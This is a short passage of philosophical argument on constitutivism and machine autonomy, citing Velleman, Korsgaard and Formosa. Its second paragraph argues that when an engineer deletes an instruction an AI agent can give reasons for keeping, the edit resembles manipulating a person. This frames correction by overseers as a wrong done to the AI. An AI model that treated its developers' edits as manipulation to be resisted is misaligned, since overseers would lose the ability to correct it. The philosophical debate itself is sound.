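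The aim that passes this test has little content. It would help an agent act intelligibly, but an agent could make sense to itself as a habitual cheat, as Velleman's swindler could. To derive a law against false records, a constitutivist also needs Korsgaard's claims about reasons that everyone shares, and an agent that rejected those claims could still set goals and understand what it was doing.

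Formosa says that worries about manipulation apply to human autonomy but not to machine autonomy. This is reasonable for CURIOUS, because an engineer who changes its formula does not bypass any judgement of its own. It would be less reasonable for an agent that could assess its instructions and give a good reason for keeping one. If an engineer deleted that instruction without considering the reason, the edit would resemble manipulating a person.
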